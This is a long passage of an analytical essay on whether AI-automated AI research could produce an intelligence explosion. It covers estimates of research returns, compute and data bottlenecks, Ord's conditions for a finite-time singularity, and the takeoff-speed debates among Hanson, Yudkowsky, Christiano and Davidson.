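The estimates of r concern what might happen after AI takes over all AI research, but people still do much of that work today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to speed itself up. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" because they reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Under self-sustaining acceleration, progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power and all other outside inputs stopped growing. Chan and colleagues relied on this work when they wrote that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold.

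The strength of the loop is the product of three factors, and progress speeds up if the product is above 1:

- **The returns to research effort.** This is r again. Cunningham and colleagues take the efficiency of AI algorithms to have tripled each year, and research inputs to have tripled too, which gives an r of 1.
- **What better software does for ability.** They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, doubling the computing power used in training goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the software is worth the same.
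- **What greater ability does for research.** This is the increase in research productivity from one more ECI point. It is the hardest factor to measure, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

Suppose r is 1 and the software becomes twice as efficient, so the next model scores 4.5 points higher. Progress keeps its pace only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point, compounded. Progress fades if the increase is smaller and accelerates if it is larger. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

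To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure even lower.

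These results are consistent with an r of 1.2 to 1.9. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce, so the outcome depends only on r. Today, at 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. The loop could therefore be too weak now but strong enough after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues, however, use a lower r than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and the choice of r greatly affects the result. The table multiplies the three factors for different values of r and different beliefs about how much AI has raised productivity since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A result above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Twofold is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, fourfold is the engineers' answer, and twelvefold is what Anthropic employees told METR in its informal polls.

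| | Twofold gain | Fourfold gain | Twelvefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| r = 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| r = 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The last column is too high because it also spreads the gain over 16 points, even though the model those employees were using presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8. Even without that column, the answer changes from "no" to "just about" if the fourfold gain is real and r is 1.9. A higher estimate of software progress would have a similar effect. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as in one estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, and research inputs still triple, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point. I still think the loop most likely falls short, because the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, but the calculation doesn't justify much more confidence than that.

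The 9% is also an average over more than a year of models. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had added 19% each, the total gain would still be fourfold, and the latest models would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

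OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This could be evidence for either side. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made this change unless it found the AI useful. But the change also means that research inputs may be growing faster than before, and if software efficiency has not been improving correspondingly faster, r has fallen.

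Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, a much wider gap than the one between 9% and 15%, which is less than twofold. The loop is too weak today on both estimates, but a few more generations of AI might close the smaller gap, while a tenfold gap would give people much longer to prepare.

### The objection from diminishing returns

Many economists doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, because research has become less productive in one field after another. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which examines various industries, products and firms. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping chip density doubling at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

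This shows that β is above zero, so a fixed team would slow down, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 doublings in 40 years, while the eighteenfold increase in researchers was a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even in the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find.

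Progress in chips did not explode because chips didn't do the research. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones but did not increase the number of engineers. An r of 5 is also generous, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Counting only people would give a lower r. The same calculation would also give a far lower r for other fields such as agriculture, where crop yields take decades to double. AI software could resemble either chips or agriculture.

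Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues that followed American firms for more than four decades. If anything, firms seemed to be getting more ideas per dollar of research, and they were about as good as before at turning ideas into growth. But the study counted ideas partly by patents, which can protect trivial ideas as well as important ones. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement, despite the heated debate, that on at least one measure steady research effort doesn't produce steady progress. This dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because an explosion is possible even if ideas do get harder to find, as long as r stays above 1.

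#### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad used diminishing returns as part of a broader case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that the claim requires very fast growth for a long time, and that because such growth is rare, anyone predicting it should have strong evidence. He examined the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom and found that neither offered evidence that strong.

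Thorstad was right about those two arguments, since Chalmers had no measurements to support his proportionality thesis and Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance. The later estimates of r partly meet his demand. But a range that starts at 0.38 is not strong evidence, and the estimates come from a small group of researchers. Whitfill, for instance, contributed to both the estimates of r and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

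Thorstad also pointed out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of Elo points. This argument is weaker, because Elo is a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. It isn't obvious which measure better reflects how useful an AI system is in research.

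#### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) apply the objection to AI. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

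The rise in research effort needed for each unit of AI progress is good evidence of diminishing returns. But as with Moore's law, this evidence doesn't rule out an explosion, which requires the research workforce to grow faster than the effort needed per unit. How steeply that effort rises also depends on the unit. Each point on a logarithmic index such as the ECI stands for the same percentage improvement in the underlying efficiency, so each is a larger absolute step than the one before.

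Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the main reply to all these objections. They argue that if AI automates AI research, the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In the historical record, the supply of researchers grew slowly, and automation would remove that limit. They are right about the limit, but whether the loop would overcome diminishing returns still depends on r, and critics can fairly reply that its value is unknown.

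#### Crowded laboratories

Another of the critics' arguments concerns λ rather than β. A company might run millions of AI researchers and find that most of them add nothing. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel helps them finish many problems sooner, but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that studies predicting an explosion assume far larger gains. If gains shrink this way, λ in Jones's equation would fall towards zero as the number of agents rose, and r would fall with it.

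Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that points to the same conclusion. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Judging by interviews with the human contributors, each 1% increase in speed cost about $2,500 when people did the work. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars of spending it had almost stopped finding new ones. Cunningham compares such agents to apple pickers who strip the lower branches but can't reach the higher ones.

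This evidence is limited. The agent's results come from a single run, and Naam says he had less experimental data than he would have liked. Extra agents may also sometimes help with hard problems, since a large swarm of them gets much of the credit for OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. And a new model can be more capable as well as cheaper to copy. The experiment shows that spending more on an existing agent is a poor substitute for a better one, but the self-improvement loop is supposed to produce better agents.

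Even a loop that is past the threshold may not stay there, because λ and β can change as research goes on. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of the work than with others, and they think this will probably cause "growth spurts". For example, if a company's software uses only half of what its chips can do, better code can at most double the speed. Similarly, if training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts one step's share to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other step. AI is likely to do best where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, so improvements of that kind may be the first to arrive and the first to run out.

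## What could hold AI research back

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 spent writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding instant but the experiments take as long as before, the project still takes 50 days, which is only twice as fast. Better coding AI can't shorten it further because the experiments are now the bottleneck.

To finish a 100-day project ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 of the days, and to finish it a hundred times as fast, 99. But this arithmetic assumes that the team keeps working in the same way. If coding took no time, the researchers could think harder about each experiment and perhaps run half as many, so the time spent on experiments would shrink too. How much a bottleneck matters depends on how far people and AI systems can work around it.

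### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. A bakery with a single oven can't bake much more bread by hiring bakers. Substitutes can replace each other, as butter and margarine do.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

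The table shows how much faster research would go if a company multiplied its researchers, human or AI, without adding computing power. The figures are calculated with the standard formula, on the assumption that researchers and computing power start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
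| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2 | 1.5x | 4.3x | 30x |

Research can never go more than twice as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by the same arithmetic as in the 100-day project. If the elasticity is 1 or above, there is no limit on the speedup.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. They then measured how much computing power per employee rose as chip rental became cheaper relative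 to wages.

The first version of the model uses raw computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and labour, which makes them strong substitutes. If researchers instead need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, as in the second version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which makes them almost perfect complements. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

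The two versions give different answers because they measure the price of computing differently. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a falling share on wages. One version uses the price of raw computing power, which fell steeply relative to wages. That companies spent a growing share on computing even as it became cheaper suggests that they were readily using it in place of labour. The other version uses the price of a single experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose even relative to wages because those models grew so fast. If companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, they probably couldn't do without it.

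If the inputs are substitutes, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then keep speeding up only if ideas became easier to find as research went on. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to start an explosion.

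Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort their second estimate. The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

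The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

The main reply to the compute objection is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a company can predict a large model's performance from models a thousandth of its size, it can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. A fixed advantage would only postpone the bottleneck, but the bottleneck could disappear if AI researchers kept getting better at making such predictions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that some improvements to algorithms don't require experiments.

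But small experiments can also mislead. The Transformer helps large models much more than small ones, so a team testing it only on small models could have underrated it. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if the best new algorithms help only in ever larger models, a company with a fixed stock of chips will eventually be unable to benefit from them. They add that new algorithms may favor large models only because companies have been building larger models every year and their researchers looked for algorithms to suit them.

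### Data that a computer can check

AI systems have learned mostly from text written by people. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies can pay experts to write demonstrations, but experts will struggle to demonstrate work better than any expert can do.

In mathematics and programming, a model can produce its own training data, because a computer can check its answers. If it attempts a hard programming problem a hundred times and only three attempts pass the tests, it can still be trained on those three. Nobody has to write a solution, and the model may find one that no person would have thought of. The method depends on answers being much easier to check than to find. Without the tests, the model would have no way to tell which attempts had succeeded.

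Many other kinds of work, such as biology, have no such quick test. A company could use another AI model to grade the work, but the first model might learn only how to get high grades, not how to do better work.

In AI research, a computer can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster, but it may take years to find out whether a new line of research was worth starting. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms and are all the feedback loop needs, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

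Even if narrow abilities advance faster than others, the gap might later close. For example, a system that was good only at AI research might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would make data less of a problem in every field.

Researchers also disagree about how much data has mattered so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress attributed to algorithms came from better data, such as better-filtered web pages. A company can benefit from filtering out bad pages only once, but practice problems with checkable answers are easier to keep producing, and AI can help write them. An opposing study found that most algorithmic progress let models get more out of the same data, in which case data may never become the bottleneck.

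### Tasks that resist automation

Even with plenty of computing power and data, AI might be unable to do some parts of AI research. The usual example is choosing what to study, which takes the kind of judgement that the agents in the NeurIPS test seemed to lack.

This weakness may be shrinking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. The company ran this test itself, and choosing the next step in a project is much easier than choosing a project that will matter in three years.

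Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask whether such tasks would prevent an explosion. They model innovation as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let a company run more software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

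Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the 100-day project, the slow half is a problem because it never shrinks. If AI took over half of the remaining slow work every year, the limit on the project's speedup would keep rising.

This is a sound reply to the claim that a single unautomated task rules out an explosion. But the six-year simulation assumes that AI does all software research, and people who stress judgement and taste doubt that assumption. Chan and colleagues, who include two of the same economists, concede that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would limit progress.

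Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure whether automation is spreading fast enough. The model treats research as many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do more of the tasks, or the work left to people will hold up the rest. It must also do more work per chip, or a company will only spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

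The model also shows how much research effort could increase despite a permanent bottleneck. Suppose that people always have to do a fifth of the tasks and AI does the rest instantly, so everyone can concentrate on that fifth. If the tasks are perfect complements, research effort can rise to five times what the same people could manage alone. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, it can rise about 62-fold. Progress would eventually slow down in both cases, because the ceiling on effort is fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, though a 62-fold increase could achieve a great deal before then.

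Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then calculates two ratios that work like r, both of which have to be above 1 for an explosion. The ratio is 3.45 for taking on new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency.

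The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with random inputs from plausible ranges, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect how much published estimates vary. The efficiency ratio was the lower one in 80% of the runs, which suggests that tasks AI cannot do are the smaller obstacle.

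That conclusion relies on Tadepalli's questionable assumption that a task's length measures its difficulty, so that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Deciding what to study may take a good researcher only an afternoon, yet it could remain hard to automate long after AI can write software that would take a person a month. Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour neat tasks applies here too. If the tasks that remain hard to automate are short, lengthening time horizons will make automation look more complete than it is. The calculation also leaves out computing power for experiments and training.

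### Time that cannot be compressed

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers are available. If a company spends three months on research and then three months training the next model, it produces a new model every six months. If AI makes the research instant, the company still needs three months for training, so it produces models only twice as fast.

Large training runs can last that long or longer, but their length is partly a choice. A company could stop a run early and accept a weaker model, or keep improving an existing one. More efficient software would also let it reach the same ability sooner, though it might instead use the time saved to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues list these workarounds and say nobody knows how much they can help.

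Some research steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which Jones's equation ignores. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could postpone an explosion, but a delay would not rule one out. If a thousand experiments must run in sequence and each takes a day, nobody can finish them in a week, but a company that now takes ten years over them could still finish in under three.

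### Growth spurts

A bottleneck can also make a temporary acceleration look like the start of a lasting one. In the earlier example of training software with two equally demanding steps, suppose AI keeps doubling the efficiency of one step while the other stays the same.

| Efficiency of the step that AI improves | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
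| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

In every row, AI doubles the efficiency of its step. But that step uses a shrinking share of the total computing power, so further improvements hardly matter. This is one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. The feedback loop may even be strong enough to sustain itself during the first doubling or two, but it then weakens even though AI keeps improving its step at the same rate.

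If AI later becomes good at the neglected step, another spurt can begin. A series of spurts could add up to a sustained acceleration if each began before the previous one had faded, which restates Davidson and colleagues' condition about the speed of automation.

METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is compatible with a one-time speedup. The overall rate of progress isn't enough to tell whether the speedup will happen only once. That would require knowing which parts of the work had improved and how much more they could improve.

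### What companies could measure

Most of the missing evidence is inside the AI companies. The most direct test of the compute bottleneck would be the randomised experiment on research teams that Ho and Whitfill favour, but Cunningham and colleagues note that it would be expensive. As cheaper alternatives, they suggest running the experiment with AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

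The survey would be cheap, but it might not reveal much about the elasticity. As the first table shows, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 1.3 times if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.5 times if it is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, the speedups are 2 times and 30 times, but no manager has experience of such an increase. An experiment with AI labour is more promising, because a company could give one team a hundred times as many agents as another.

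Companies could also check their records to see how often small experiments correctly predicted what would work in large models, and whether the experiments had to grow as the models did. This would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

Tadepalli considers the most valuable thing to measure to be how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient at a fixed task. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85% of runs in the fastest fifth.

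To estimate r properly, researchers also need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run these systems. The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues propose could cover all these figures, along with evidence about each possible bottleneck.

Anthropic already has some of the evidence about tasks that resist automation. Tadepalli reports that the company has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. It has published only the totals. If it released the ratings for each category every few months, outsiders could see whether the least automated tasks were catching up or the same few remained behind.

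## How sudden the change could be

If none of these bottlenecks stops AI research from speeding up, the change could still take ten years or ten weeks. The equation in "When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades" is a poor guide to how long it would take. When the returns to research effort are above 1, its solution goes to infinity at a definite date, which implies unlimited progress in the last days before that date. Ord's August 2026 paper attributes this result to two assumptions made for convenience, one about the form of the equation and one about how quickly an improvement feeds back into research.

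### Speeding up without a final date

Once AI does all the research, Jones's equation makes the speed of progress proportional to a fixed power of A, the efficiency of the software. Ord lets the speed be any function f(A) and asks how long A would take to reach infinity. A small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A), so the answer is the sum of all these times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A's starting value to infinity

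If the sum is finite, A goes to infinity at the date t*; otherwise, A stays finite on every date, however steeply it climbs.

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If they instead take a year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, each doubling is still shorter than the last, so growth is still faster than exponential. But ten doublings take about 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total time rises without limit, so only finitely many doublings happen by any given date.

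The function f(A) = A log A produces roughly the slower pattern. Ord suggests it could arise if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Kurzweil had favoured the same form because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Ord admits that few functions behave this way. Raising A to the power 1.001 is enough to produce a singularity, while growth could easily fall below the exponential rate if ideas get harder to find. His more important argument concerns how long each loop takes.

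An AI system has to be built before it can help design its successor, so progress comes in finite steps. If a company completed one round of redesign a month and squared its software's efficiency each time, from 10 to 100 to 10,000, the figure after a year would have more than four thousand digits. That is absurdly large but still finite. To reach infinity by a given date, the company would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then.

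Ord turns this into a theorem. A singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains from all the loops add up without limit. If the nth loop takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity, however large the gains. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is one even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to A.

A shrinking doubling time does not prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each improves on its predecessor by a larger factor, first two, then four, then sixteen. The doubling time would fall from six months to three and then to one and a half, but the company would still release only two models a year. People would have two chances a year to inspect a new model before the company used it to build the next, though each inspection would have to cover a much larger change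 than the last.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early account of how the time between generations of computers could shrink. He noted that computing costs halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve in two years. The same money would then pay for more artificial scientists, who would cut costs even faster.

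In Solomonoff's equations, the scientific community becomes infinite after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. Cutting spending to a hundredth of the highest level lengthens the wait less than fivefold. Solomonoff took such infinities to mean that the equations were no longer valid. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in eleven years, and compared the effect to a century of inventions, from cars and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

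Ord retells the idea with rounder numbers. In this version, AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take exactly four years. The table also shows what happens if no doubling can take less than a month.

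| Doubling | Length without a floor | Finished at month | Length with a one-month floor | Finished at month | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 | 24 months | 24 | 2x |
| 2 | 12 months | 36 | 12 months | 36 | 4x |
| 3 | 6 months | 42 | 6 months | 42 | 8x |
| 4 | 3 months | 45 | 3 months | 45 | 16x |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 32x |
| 6 | 3 weeks | 47.25 | 1 month | 47.5 | 64x |
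| 10 | 1.4 days | 47.95 | 1 month | 51.5 | 1,024x |
| 17 | 16 minutes | just under 48 | 1 month | 58.5 | 131,072x |

With the one-month floor, the steps stop shrinking after 46.5 months. Speed then grows at an ordinary exponential rate, doubling every month and increasing about four thousandfold a year.

A floor on the length of each loop keeps growth from becoming infinite, but it does little to help anyone who has to respond. An observer would have seen only two doublings after three years. The next three would take less than eleven months in total, and twelve more would follow within a year. A floor of six months would be much easier to respond to, because growth would then settle at fourfold a year. For practical purposes, the length of the shortest possible loop matters more than whether the curve has a singularity.

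The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that a singularity doesn't require machines to double in speed with each generation. In Ord's account, Moravec found that a singularity still occurs if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Moravec considered his model's assumptions too optimistic, according to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020).

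Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the model also changed. Each of these generation times could get much shorter but would probably reach some minimum.

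He expects an explosion to begin with exponential growth at a human pace. The growth rate then climbs until the loop reaches its minimum length, after which growth continues as a much faster exponential and finally levels off. In the table, the growth rate climbs during the first 46.5 months, and the monthly doublings that follow are the fast exponential.

The fast exponential depends on each loop adding the same percentage. If each loop added a fixed amount, growth would become linear, and if the percentage kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential despite the floor. The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. Progress might continue to the limits of intelligence, or it might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. Two explosions that started from different AI systems could therefore end at different levels.

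It would be hard to tell in advance which course an explosion would take, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process, and slow growth in one period can be made up later. An estimate of r above 1 over the past few years is some evidence for an explosion, but it can't confirm one without strong assumptions about future years. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

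### The dispute over takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Solomonoff's example would count as moderate even without a floor, at least until its final days.

The economist Robin Hanson had already debated fast takeoff with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors and that a company called UberTool claimed to have found a set of tools that improve one another. The company planned to keep the tools secret, improve them in rapid cycles and emerge with costs low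 enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade anyone to believe it.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to outpace everyone else with a small team that kept improving its own tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed well placed to pull ahead, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and it broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. On this view, a single AI project should find it hard to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

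Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He relied heavily on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A mouse may make a programmer a little faster, but the programmer's brain stays the same. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, which did let one species take over the world.

Hanson's point about small insights has held up reasonably well, since AI companies improve their models by testing many small fixes and discarding most of them. But the need for many insights may not protect the rest of the world as he expected. If Chan and colleagues are right that one developer could run the equivalent of several million top researchers, a company could have the large community of builders Hanson described inside its own data centres.

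Yudkowsky also argued that a slow takeoff is improbable because it would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. If they diminish too quickly, self-improvement stops, and if they don't, it explodes. He said that nobody could calculate the path of a hard takeoff, but a commenter on his post *Hard Takeoff* objected that someone who can't calculate the path can't know that a slow takeoff requires such precise conditions either. Ord's work strengthens the objection because, if each loop takes at least six months, a wide range of gains would produce growth that was quick but far from instantaneous.

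#### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to replace these labels with something measurable. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build AI a little short of the most powerful kind first, and he thought even this weaker AI would transform the economy.

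The name "slow takeoff" is misleading. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year. Output could pass Christiano's test by doubling in eight years, then four, then two, then one, which would take the world from unusually rapid growth to a doubling every year within fifteen years. The doubling times shrink as Solomonoff's steps do, but over a longer period. If they continued to halve, output would go to infinity after 16 years, so even a slow takeoff can follow a curve that has a singularity.

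World output has probably failed such a test at least once. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found a likely case between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Estimates of output in that era are very rough, and even a fast doubling then took far longer than a human lifetime.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano located the disagreement in the years before very powerful AI arrives. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, while his opponents see reasons why they won't have. The difference matters for preparation because, as the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious beforehand, and would let people test AI systems slightly below the human level and bring governments on board. A slow takeoff would also mean that AI had a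 large effect on the world sooner.

The test has a weakness because it measures the economy and not the AI. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and that part grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Starting at 100, total output reaches 112, 205 and 1,108 over the next three years. It doubles within one year before it has ever doubled in four, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this objection. The same result could occur if firms were slow to adopt AI and a decade of steady improvement then showed up in output all at once.

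In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by what AI could do. He defined it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish this speed from how fast AI's impact on the world grows. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That post compares his forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden steps.

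### Jumps in older technologies

People who expect smooth progress often appeal to history. AI Impacts tried to check whether history supports them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record rises by two units a year from 600, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800, a hundred years' progress has happened in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counted discontinuities of ten years or more and called those of a hundred years or more large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point definitely broke from it.

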